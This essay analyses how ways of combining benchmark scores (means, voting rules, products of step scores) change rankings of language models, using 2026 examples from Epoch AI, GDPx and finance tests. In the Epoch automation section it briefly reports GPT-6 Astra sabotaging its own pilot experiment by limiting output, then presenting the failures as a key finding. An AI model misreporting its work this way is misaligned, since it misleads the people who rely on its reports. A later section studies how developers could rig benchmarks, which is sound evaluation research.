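Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, claim more broadly that tests of "intelligence" fail to predict which models are better at practical tasks. They compare models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with the ratings LMArena's voters give the same models. In the ARC-AGI puzzles, a model has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. A model that scores higher on the puzzles does not necessarily have a higher rating. They also plot results on OpenBookQA (school science questions), entity extraction (picking out names and similar items from text) and StackUnseen (recent programming questions), and again the trends differ.

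This claim concerns how models rank rather than how high they score, but it is only loosely related to the question of aggregate scores. ARC-AGI is one kind of puzzle, not an average of several tests, and it is compared with votes and three other subtasks, none of which is a whole piece of work. The result suggests that one narrow test is a poor stand-in for others, which is, if anything, a reason to average over many.

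Dhar and colleagues in fact define the quality they would rather measure, generality, as an average:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

The right-hand side is the expected score of model M on a task t drawn from Q, the distribution of tasks people use the model for. A leaderboard's mean score estimates this only if its tests resemble tasks drawn from Q.

Dhar and colleagues then point out that even a correct mean is not enough to choose a model. Suppose one model completes 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, while another completes 60% of each. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, both average 60%, but a firm with mostly easy work should buy the first and a firm with mostly hard work should buy the second. They therefore want evaluators to plot success against difficulty, and propose a measure of generality, Γ, equal to one divided by the spread of that curve.

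Plotting the curve is a good idea, but ranking models by Γ would give strange results. If a model completes every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, its squared spread under the formula is 2³/12, which gives a Γ of about 1.22. A model that completes every task up to difficulty 4 gets 0.43, although it can do everything the first one can and more. Γ describes the shape of a model's abilities, so a buyer would still need to know how difficult a task the model can complete.

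### Mathematics and software in opposite orders

In the autumn of 2026, two leading models ranked differently in mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI calculates domain-specific versions of its Capabilities Index (ECI), each using only benchmarks from that domain. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164.

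Lee's analysis is undated, but it must predate 23 October, because GPT-5.6 Sol was still third on the general index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that by that day Astra had risen to 169, sharing first place with Claude Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.1 had risen to 166. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as results come in, so a value means little without its date. Epoch AI also changes its method, and on 4 November it moved to a Bayesian model, which it says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty (*Our latest work*).

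On the general index's scale, a three-point lead corresponds to about 6 percentage points on a benchmark with a slope as gentle as WeirdML's and about 16 on one as steep as ARC-AGI's, for models near the middle of the range. That would matter to a software firm, if the lead is real. In Epoch AI's data on earlier models, the 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1 and 4.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the software index were that precise and the errors were independent, a three-point gap would be between 1.5 and 2.5 standard errors. The software index is probably less precise because it uses fewer benchmarks. Astra's two-point lead on the general index is even less certain.

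The longer record makes the split more believable. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) compared Claude models' domain scores with their general scores. The software advantage lasted through most generations. The weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had mathematics scores within a point of their general scores. A chance result in one pair of models wouldn't produce this pattern, although repeated use of the same benchmarks might.

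So a software firm that bought the model ranked first on the general index may have bought the weaker model for its purpose. But the software index is also built from benchmark scores, so someone still has to check its ranking against actual work.

### Eleven tasks from Epoch AI's own staff

Epoch AI has started to test AI agents on its own work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier trial in which the researcher Anson Ho gave agents tasks that were a regular part of the job, and they failed all of them. The Epoch Automation Reports extend this testing to the wider organisation.

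For the October 2026 edition, Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model received about the same context as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

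In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), evaluators scored the results against rubrics listing the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the models' work on every task if an employee had submitted it, so the 65% does not mean that the models finished that share of the tasks. When asked to run a pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to work from, but it crammed so much into a chart that it was hard to read. Both models did better on clearly defined work such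 as coding and data analysis.

Here are the index and the work side by side for the two leaders:

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General ECI, Lee's analysis | 166 | 164 |
| Mathematics ECI, same analysis | 170 | below 170 |
| Software ECI, same analysis | 164 | 167 |
| General ECI, 23 October | 169 | 166 |
| Epoch AI's work tasks, October | 65% | 65% |

Astra leads on the general index and the two models tie at 65% on the work tasks, but 11 tasks are too few to show that the index mis-ranks them. Suppose the difference between the models' scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is an assumed figure but a modest one for work this varied. The average difference over 11 tasks then has a standard error of 20/√11, or about 6 points, and a 95% interval of about 13 points either way. The tie is therefore compatible with a substantial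 lead for either model. Counting wins doesn't help much, because one model would have to beat the other on at least 10 of the 11 tasks for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

Ranking all six models has a second limit. Even if their scores on the work were exact, their rank correlation with the index would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The correlation would still be significant if one pair of neighbouring models were in the wrong order, but not if the rankings differed much more than that.

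Eleven tasks are much better for showing whether models fall short of a standard than for ranking them finely. If the best models fall short of an employee's standard on all eleven, that is good evidence that they can't take over this kind of job unaided, however they rank against each other. A rough ranking is still informative. Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even on the well-defined tasks that the best closed models did well.

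Hong and colleagues also removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task keeps the test difficult, but the average now leaves out a part of the job that a model can do, which helps any model that makes worse charts than Fable 5.1. A buyer who needs many basic charts would want the task included.

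The November edition tested newer models. On 11 November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had just set an index record of 174. Six days later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the top two on the index, met the employee standard. This finding, too, is about the models' level of performance.

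The ranking also depends on the outcome measured. If Epoch AI counted only the tasks it would accept without changes, the models in October would all have tied at or near zero, leaving no ranking for an index to predict. The share of rubric items met does rank the models, but a manager who has to check and repair every result may care more about how long the repairs take.

### Agreement and conflict among tests of work

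Larger tests of professional work put roughly the same models at the top as the index does. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx from 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in fifth place with 10.9%, was the best model from a company other than OpenAI and Anthropic. If the scores are treated as shares of tasks passed, Astra's lead over Fable is less than one standard error, and its lead over Carbon is about 2.4 standard errors.

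Kan and colleagues also call GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, although it ranks first overall. Their finding fits the split in Epoch AI's indices one generation earlier, and it comes from a different organisation using its own tasks. Buyers choosing a model for software engineering therefore have some reason to distrust an overall ranking, even one based on tests of work.

The evidence on coding is mixed. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra equalled Claude Fable 5 on a separate index of coding agents, at lower cost. Fable 5 is the predecessor of Fable 5.1, so Astra could match the older model and still trail the newer one. The two indices may also emphasize different kinds of coding.

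Sometimes models rank in the same order on a general index and on practical work, but the size of the gap between them differs. ProPakistani reported that when Fable 5 came out, it led GPT-5.5 Pro by one point on the ECI. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human evaluators judge a model's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 15.8% for Fable 5 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5 on this index, a difference of more than three standard errors on 240 projects.

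The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.5 is not the Pro version, which might have done better. Still, a buyer who saw the one-point lead might have treated the models as interchangeable and chosen the cheaper one. When most projects fail, a modest improvement in ability can double the number that pass, so models with similar index scores may differ greatly in how much of their work is accepted.

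Rankings for office work can also depend on which part of the product someone judges. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol perform similarly on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. But Astra leads by about 90 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, which tests models on long simulated business projects, so it should win about 63% of direct comparisons. On that test, Artificial Analysis found that Astra improved on its predecessor in analysis quality but got worse in presentation, where GPT-5.6 Sol still led every model. A consultancy that sends slides straight to clients could reasonably rank the two models in the opposite order from a research desk that rewrites everything.

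The tests conflict most clearly over open-weight models. These models did poorly on Epoch AI's tasks, but on AutomationBench-AA, where models run workflows across office applications, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 62% against 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra led with 69%. Both results may be right, because running a specified workflow is a different job from designing an experiment or a clear chart. An office could do well using a model to route invoices even if the same model would be a poor choice for writing its research reports.

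## What averaging does to the order of models

Some of the disagreement between rankings can come from the averaging itself, as two invented models show:

| | Subtask 1 | Subtask 2 | Subtask 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| A minus B | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.10 | −0.02 |

If model A beats model B by 2 points on each of two subtasks but loses by 10 points on a third, B has the higher mean even though A does better on two of the three. The difference between the two means equals the mean of the differences, which here is 2 points in B's favor.

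### The subtask with the widest spread

A subtask affects the order of models more when their scores on it are more spread out. Suppose scores on three unrelated subtasks have standard deviations of 2, 2 and 10 points. The subtasks are weighted equally, but the last one accounts for 10² / (2² + 2² + 10²), or 93%, of the variance in the mean. Real subtask scores are usually correlated, which makes the imbalance less extreme. Even so, a saturated test barely affects the order, so a suite of a dozen tests can in effect rank the leading models on the two or three hardest.

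Averaging can also hide topic-level differences in real financial scores. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports topic-by-topic scores for 12 models on multiple-choice questions generated from textbooks. Its personal finance benchmark has 199 questions on 11 topics. GPT-5.4 does better than GPT-4.1-mini on seven of the 11, but the unweighted mean of the topic scores is 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 80.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. The smaller model makes up the difference on debt management (84% against 53%) and life insurance (83% against 50%). The means are too close to rank the two models, but counting the topics each one wins would favor GPT-5.4.

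The mean ranks models correctly when a point is worth the same on every subtask and the weights match the work. Suppose a firm's work consists of equal numbers of the three kinds of task in the first table, and each score is the share of tasks done properly. B then does 77 tasks in 100 properly and A does 75, so the firm should choose B. But people use the mean without knowing whether either condition holds.

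### Equal weights are still weights

Suppose Model X scores 90 on questions about tables and 70 on coding, while Model Y scores 80 and 82. Y has the higher average, 81 to 80. If someone adds a second table test on which both models repeat their earlier table scores, X leads by 83.3 to 80.7. The new test adds no information about either model, but it raises the weight of table questions from a half to two thirds. A financial suite that includes FinQA, ConvFinQA and TAT-QA similarly gives extra weight to table questions.

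GLUE also weights skills unevenly. Four of its nine tasks ask whether one sentence follows from another, or recast a different problem in that form. Three ask whether two sentences mean the same thing. Grammar and sentiment get one task each. Because each task counts equally, inference makes up 44% of the total score and grammar 11%, a split that nobody defended as a description of language understanding.

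Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, propose grouping similar tasks. The evaluator can either split a fixed weight among the members of each group, or rank the models within each group and then combine the group rankings. They tried both methods on seven small language models, with measures of performance, computational efficiency and social bias. Each task had four efficiency measures, so without grouping, efficiency had the largest effect on the combined ranking. They then gave the performance group a weight of 0.4 and the other two groups 0.3 each. DeBERTa had the best average performance, but splitting the group weights put DistilBERT first, and ranking within groups put ALBERT first.

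Grouping subtasks keeps duplicates from getting extra weight in the average, but someone still has to define the groups and choose their weights. Those weights could come from records of what people use models for, which a table of scores does not contain.

### Scores on different scales

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, show what can go wrong when the scores are in different units. They use three invented systems and six measures, on all of which a lower figure is better:

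| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 16.72 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 13 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 19.61 |
| C | 0.0 | 3 | 15 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 20.23 |

A comes first because measure 3 has the largest numbers. Reporting that measure in a unit a hundred times larger changes its values to 0.10, 0.13 and 0.15. The sums are then 6.82, 6.74 and 5.38, and the order reverses, although no system has changed.

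Language benchmarks usually have a milder version of this problem, such as GLUE's mix of accuracies and correlation coefficients. A common remedy is to standardise each subtask by subtracting the models' average score and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes the units, but it also gives a saturated test, whose remaining differences may be mostly luck, as much influence as a test that separates the models well. Each model's standardised score also depends on which other models are in the table. With only two models, every standardised score is +1 or −1, so the mean ranks them by the number of subtasks each wins, and A beats B in the first example.

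With the geometric mean, which SPEC used for computer hardware, rescaling a subtask's units doesn't change the order of models. Multiplying one subtask's scores by 100 multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same factor. In the first example, A's geometric mean is the cube root of 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.724, and B's is 0.758. B's lead grows because the geometric mean depends on ratios, and 0.60 is 20% more than 0.50.

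The geometric mean compares scores by their ratios, which is odd for test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80% on an easier one, and a single zero makes the whole mean zero. Nine of the 13 models in QuantEval would have a geometric mean of zero because none of their trading strategies ran. (Multiplying the success rates of the steps in one job is a separate calculation with its own justification.) The choice between arithmetic and geometric means hardly matters when all the scores are high. Rofin and colleagues found that the two means gave the same top seven systems on both GLUE and SuperGLUE.

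### Counting wins instead of points

A more drastic remedy is to discard the scores and keep only the order of the models on each subtask. The methods for combining these orders come from social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions. They treat subtasks as voters and models as candidates.

Take five subtasks. On three of them the order is A, B, C, and on the other two it is B, C, A. The well-known rules disagree about the winner:

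| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | Average share of rivals that a model beats | B 0.7, A 0.6, C 0.2 |
| Borda count | Two points for first place, one for second, none for last | B 7, A 6, C 2 |
| Plurality | Number of first places | A 3, B 2, C 0 |
| Condorcet winner | The model that beats each rival on more subtasks than it loses | A, by 3–2 against both |
| Kemeny consensus | The order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the subtasks | A, B, C, with 4 disagreements |

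B beats one of its two rivals on three subtasks and both on the other two, so its win rate is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 0.7. When there are no ties, the Borda count always ranks models in the same order as the win rate, because it gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each subtask.

Without C, A leads B by 0.6 to 0.4 because it beats B on three of the five subtasks. C had no chance of winning, but the order of A and B depends on whether C is in the table.

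The win rate has some merit here because it reflects A's last-place finishes on two subtasks, behind even a weak model, which A's 3–2 record against B does not show. The number of places between two models roughly indicates the size of the gap between them. But the number of weak models in a table is arbitrary and can be manipulated. If B's maker entered five near-copies of C, B's win rate would rise to 0.9 while A's stayed at 0.6.

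Colombo and colleagues prefer the Kemeny consensus, which places a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. In the example, the Kemeny order has four disagreements and the runner-up (B, A, C) has five. Checking every possible order means checking six for three models but more than 3.6 million for ten, and no known method of finding the best order is fast in general. They therefore publish rankings based on Borda counts as an approximation, which can pick a different winner, as the table shows.

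Every rule of this kind also ignores the size of a failure. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, compared ordinary scores with rankings built from pairwise wins. They used the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model has a strength p and beats a rival with probability

p_i / (p_i + p_j)

In one test, researchers attached long random strings to 5% of the outputs of some text-generating models. The damaged models fell to near the bottom under two measures based on edit distance, while the ranking from pairwise wins barely changed. A bank may be unable to use a model that ruins one in 20 memos, but a count of wins would rank that model near the top if its memos were slightly better most of the time.

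### Arrow's theorem and its exceptions

The flaws in these rules are not a matter of poor design. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule for combining rankings must have some such flaw. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem for benchmarks. With at least three models and three subtasks, no rule that uses only the subtasks' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

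- It produces a consistent overall order for every possible combination of subtask rankings.
- If every subtask puts A above B, the overall order does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the subtasks order those two, whatever other models are in the table.
- No single subtask dictates the overall order.

Win rate and Borda fail the third condition, as the example with C showed. Deciding each pair by majority meets the third condition but fails the first. If the models rank A, B, C on one subtask, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2–1, so no overall order agrees with all three results.

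The theorem does not apply to the arithmetic mean, which uses scores rather than ranks, and adding a model never changes the order of two others. Rofin and colleagues measured this on GLUE by starting with two random systems, adding the others one at a time and counting how often the first two swapped places. The pair swapped about eight times per run under Borda and never under the mean. However, the mean assumes that a point on one subtask equals a point on another, which the rank-based rules were meant to avoid.

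In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined when majority voting does work. They used HELM's results on the 57 subjects of MMLU, treating metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as the voters. Majority voting can produce cycles in this data. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. They searched over models and metrics and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding one model to the comparison reversed the order of two others by average rank.

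But Arrow's first condition demands that a rule cope with every conceivable set of rankings, and real rankings have structure. Gordienko and colleagues identify three kinds of structure, any one of which guarantees that majority voting gives a consistent order and meets Arrow's other conditions. (The guarantee for the first two kinds needs an odd number of voters.)

In a single-peaked set of rankings, the models can be lined up so that each metric ranks one model first and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. On questions about human aging, for example, one version of GPT-4 ranks first on accuracy, another on length, and GPT-3.5 on time. Putting the version that ranks first on length in the middle of the line shows that these rankings are single-peaked, and that version beats each of the others on two of the three metrics. In a group-separable set, any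 selection of models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other. In the last kind, any two metrics order at most one pair of models differently.

In 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics tried, at least one of these held on all 57 subjects. Majority voting gave a consistent order in 94% of single-subject cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

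There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. The combinations that passed most reliably used only accuracy metrics, and those were four variants of exact match, so their agreement is unsurprising. With one accuracy metric and two measures of cost, the share of consistent orders fell to 81%. Most of the model sets were also small (the random ones had three to five models), and larger sets satisfied the conditions less often. The study treated metrics as voters, so anyone applying its result to an ordinary leaderboard would first have to repeat the check with subtasks as voters.

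If majority voting gives no consistent order, the paper recommends looking for a model that beats every other and, failing that, reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. This is sensible, because a shortlist of three is more useful to a buyer than a first place that depends on the aggregation rule.

### How far real leaderboards move

Colombo and colleagues re-ranked the systems on three leaderboards using Borda counts, and the winner stayed the same on each. Kendall's tau between the mean-based and Borda orders was 0.92 for GLUE's 105 systems, 0.91 for SuperGLUE's 24, and 0.82 for the 15 on XTREME, a multilingual suite. Individual systems could still move several places. PolyGlot dropped from third to sixth on XTREME, but the mean had barely separated it from the system just below it, as both averages rounded to 80.6.

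*Vote'n'Rank* tried eight voting rules on leaderboards with later entries. Two gave a different winner from the mean on GLUE, and seven did on SuperGLUE, if ties and the case where no system beat all the others count as different. Much of the change came from the human baseline. People had the best score on several tasks and lower scores on others, so rules that reward first places moved them up by as many as 13 positions on GLUE, to second. They won SuperGLUE outright under three of the rules. The claim that models had overtaken people on these tests, which helped to retire GLUE, therefore depends partly on averaging the scores.

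Some of that paper's figures seem inconsistent. Borda and the mean rank the same seven of GLUE's 30 systems at the top and the same seven at the bottom. Even if the order within the top, middle and bottom groups were random, Kendall's tau would average about 0.63, but the paper reports 0.41. The overlaps are safer to rely on, and they suggest that Borda changes the ranking little.

Rofin and colleagues also found that 10 of the 22 systems on SuperGLUE could become the Condorcet winner under some choice of task weights. T5, for example, would win if two reading comprehension tasks each had half the weight. On GLUE, only nine of 97 systems could win under any weights. Weighting therefore can't make a weak system win, but it can decide which of several strong systems does, and that is the choice a buyer needs help with.

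The rule matters most when the subtasks disagree. Zhang and Hardt measure this disagreement, which they call diversity, with the formula

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

Here n is the number of subtasks and m the number of models. A model's rank total is the sum of its ranks over all subtasks, and S is the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their average. The diversity is 0 if the models rank in the same order on every subtask and close to 1 if the orders look random. In the example with five subtasks, the rank totals are 9, 8 and 13, so S is 14 and the diversity is 0.72.

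They then looked for the largest reordering that a supposedly irrelevant change could cause. For win-rate rankings, they added other models. For averages, they mixed random labels into some tasks' answer keys, which narrows the gaps between scores on those tasks but keeps their order. If 70% of the items in subtask 3 of the first example were given random labels, B's lead there would shrink from 10 points to about 3, and A would take first place overall.

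Across 18 suites, the more diverse ones were also more sensitive to changes. No suite achieved a better trade-off than the straight line between two extremes: copies of a single test, which are perfectly stable, and random rankings, which are perfectly diverse. This is partly built in, since reweighting can't change the order when all the subtasks agree. The measure also describes the worst case the search found, and ordinary changes would do less damage. Spoiling an answer key is also arguably a relevant change, because it destroys information about how much better one model is than another. Still, the result is a problem for leaderboards meant to reflect practical work, because such work takes many different skills, and the broader the suite, the more its order depends on how someone combines the scores.

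### How many subtasks it takes to reach first place

A developer who wants the top position can train a model on the test data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many subtasks the developer would have to train on under different rules. The calculation assumes that training on a subtask produces a perfect score there and leaves the other scores unchanged.

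Suppose that a model averages 70 over 20 subtasks and the leader averages 75. To match the leader's mean, the model needs 20 × 5 = 100 more points in total. If its two worst scores are 40 and 50, its developer can add 110 points by cheating to get perfect scores on those two subtasks. If models are ranked by win rate instead, a perfect score on a subtask adds only the share of rivals that the model overtakes there, so the developer has to cheat on more subtasks.

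The table gives the number of subtasks needed for the median model in each suite. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning tasks.

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The win rate looks far safer when judged by the median model, which is not a serious contender for first place on a list of 4,507. The share of models that could reach the top by training on five subtasks or fewer is more relevant. On BIG-Bench Hard that share is 0.98% under the mean, 0.49% under the win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority, so pairwise majority is the hardest to rig for models already near the top. On MMLU the shares are 14% under the mean and 5% under both of the others, with wide and overlapping intervals. The assumption of perfect scores also exaggerates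 the effect of leaked test data.

Stanford's HELM project has moved from win rates to mean scores. It started with the win rate because its tests used different metrics. Gordienko and colleagues report that its HELM Capabilities leaderboard used the mean score in 2025, because win rates depend on which models are present and swing with small changes in scores. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also reports mean scores, and its best open-weight model is a Qwen3 model with a mean of 0.786. The project gave up some protection against rigging so that adding new models wouldn't change the order of the existing ones, which is reasonable if the organisers can keep the test data secret.

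### From the average to one financial topic

A buyer with a particular job may not need an overall ranking. Islam and colleagues checked how well the average predicts the order of models on each topic, treating six commercial and six open models separately. In corporate finance, with 685 questions on 20 topics, the Spearman correlation averaged 0.84 for the commercial models and 0.70 for the open ones. In personal finance, the figures were 0.80 and 0.64.

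Two of the corporate topics matter a good deal to someone who values companies:

| Model | Mean of 20 topics | Stock and bond valuation | Cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 89% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 63% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69% | 89% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 62% | 66% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 66% | 52% |

GPT-5.4 ranks third on average but last on stock and bond valuation, where it scores 26 points below a much smaller model in the same family. The rank correlation between topic scores and the average is 0.44 for valuation and 0.66 for cost of capital. The published percentages are consistent with a valuation set of 38 questions, which would make the 26-point gap about 2.8 standard errors. This is weaker evidence than a gap of that size would usually be, because it is the most striking of many possible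 comparisons.

Noise must explain part of why the correlations fall below 1, although Islam and colleagues read the gap as a sign that averages hide real differences in competence. A corporate finance topic has about 34 questions, so the difference between two mid-range scores has a standard error of about 12 points, and the three weakest commercial models are within 10 points of each other on average. If the top three always kept their order and luck alone arranged the bottom three, the average correlation would be about 0.89, not far above the 0.84 observed. Personal finance has only about 18 questions per topic, so luck could affect its rankings even more.

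The mean, Borda and majority voting all rank Gemini 3.1 Pro first, because it is first or joint first on 16 of the 20 corporate topics. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the questions, and Claude Opus 4.6, the runner-up, checked them. If this gave either model an advantage, no way of combining the topic scores would correct for it.

### What no rule can add

None of these studies compared its rankings with the quality of finished work. Rofin and colleagues say that there is no correct order against which to judge the rules. Researchers have instead tested whether an order stays the same despite new models, missing scores or tampering. Those properties are useful, but even an alphabetical list of the models would have all three, so they don't show that a ranking reflects the quality of the models' work.

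Changing the aggregation rule can fix a ranking that resulted from the units used, duplicated tests or the choice of rival models, but every rule uses the same subtask scores. Suppose two models have identical scores on every subtask, but only one chooses defensible growth rates when it values a company. Any rule that treats the models alike will rank them equally, whatever the weights, because a weight can only multiply a recorded score. Likewise, no weighting of FinQA scores can show which model would have found the right page unaided.

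## Why good parts do not make a finished piece of work

An average lets a strong score on one subtask make up for a weak score on another, but in practical work a strong step often can't make up for a weak one. If an analyst finds the right pages, picks the right figures and links the formulas properly but chooses an indefensible growth rate, the valuation is still wrong. When every step has to be right, the chance of finishing the job depends on the product of the step scores, and ranking two models by that product can reverse their order under the mean.

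### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that a valuation has four steps, and that each score is the probability that a model gets the step right:

| | Find the pages | Pick the figures | Build the spreadsheet | Choose the growth rate | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Model B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

A has the higher mean, but B would get about 50 valuations in 100 right and A only 47. The product punishes A for its one weak step. An extra point on A's growth-rate score would add 0.94 of a point to its product, while an extra point on one of its strong steps would add only 0.48. The mean rises by a quarter of a point in both cases. (The geometric mean of the four scores would also put B first, but it can't account for steps that nobody tested.)

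If one model is better at every step, it has both the higher mean and the higher product, so a reversal requires each model to be better at something. Length alone doesn't cause one either. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the rule for N independent steps with the same error rate ε:

probability of finishing = (1 − ε)^N

A model that gets 2% of steps wrong finishes 67% of 20-step jobs, and one that gets 5% wrong finishes 36%. Adding steps lowers both figures but never changes which is higher.

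How often the work uses each skill matters more. If the valuation used each of A's three strong skills twice and the growth rate once, A would finish 44% of jobs and B 30%, so the mean would have ranked the two models correctly.

Now suppose the job also requires the model to check its own work before sending it, and no test in the suite covers this. If A does the check properly 60% of the time and B 90%, the products become 0.28 for A and 0.45 for B. B's lead has grown from less than three points to almost 17, but A still has the higher published average. If the suite had included checking as a fifth subtask, the averages would have ranked the models correctly, with 0.81 for A and 0.85 for B.

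This arithmetic assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that nobody corrects a model's mistakes, but neither assumption is safe.

### Errors that fall on the same cases

B gets each of the four steps wrong for 16% of companies. If they are the same companies every time, B finishes 84% of valuations. If B never makes more than one error on the same company, the errors spoil 64% of valuations and it finishes only 36%. A finishes between 44% and 50%, a narrower range because most of its errors come from one step. With the same step scores, B is therefore 34 points ahead of A if each model's errors overlap completely and eight points behind if they never do.

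*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) shows that multiplying the success probabilities of single steps can overstate or understate the chance of completing the whole task, even when each probability is perfectly accurate. In one of its examples, the product is 1/4 but the true chance of success is zero. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes the same problem in tax cases that require five linked decisions. Whole-case accuracy is higher than the product when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and lower when errors are scattered or occur in handovers between workers.

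An early mistake that carries into later steps also distorts the scores for those steps. Suppose a model classifies a product correctly 80% of the time, then finds the right tax rate 90% of the time if the classification was right and never if it was wrong. It completes 72% of cases correctly. Its score on the second step, measured inside the job, is also 72%, so multiplying the two scores gives 58% and counts the classification errors twice. The correct calculation multiplies each step's success rate *given that the earlier steps succeeded*. A separate subtask with clean inputs comes close to measuring this rate, provided the model works as well in the middle of a long job as on a fresh question.

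*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the product rule on 19 models. The models sent requests to simulated web services, with obstacles such as an expired login or a rejected form. They did 241 subtasks separately and then worked through chains of up to 20. The paper predicted each model's results on the chains by multiplying its pass rates on the separate subtasks. For chains of two, the prediction was within 0.1 points of the result. For chains of 20, the prediction was 41.4%, but the models completed 74.4%.

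Part of that gap comes from the grading, which checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that something later depends on. The other likely cause is that errors cluster. Of 219 failed runs on these chains, 169 did the work correctly but delivered an answer with something wrong or missing, and 167 of those came from two of the nine simulated worlds. Runs typically failed at the same places as many others, rather than facing a small, constant risk at every step.

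The models' order also changed. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the separate subtasks but came 12th on the longest chains, while GPT-5.5 went from eighth to first. The rank correlation between the two rankings is about 0.51 across the 19 models. The ranking on the longest chains is based on only 11 chains, with five attempts each, and every model's interval overlaps every other's. The change in order could therefore be due to chance, though the fall in scores is well supported.

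### Catching a mistake before it counts

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, suggests that success on long tasks falls faster than a constant error rate would predict, because agents are bad at detecting and undoing early mistakes. This can't fully explain the drop, because the product rule already assumes that no mistake is ever undone. For success to fall faster than the rule predicts, later steps must be harder, or the same step must be harder within a job than on its own.

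Repair works in the other direction. If a model gets a step right with probability p and catches and fixes a share c of its mistakes, the step ends up right with probability

p + (1 − p)c

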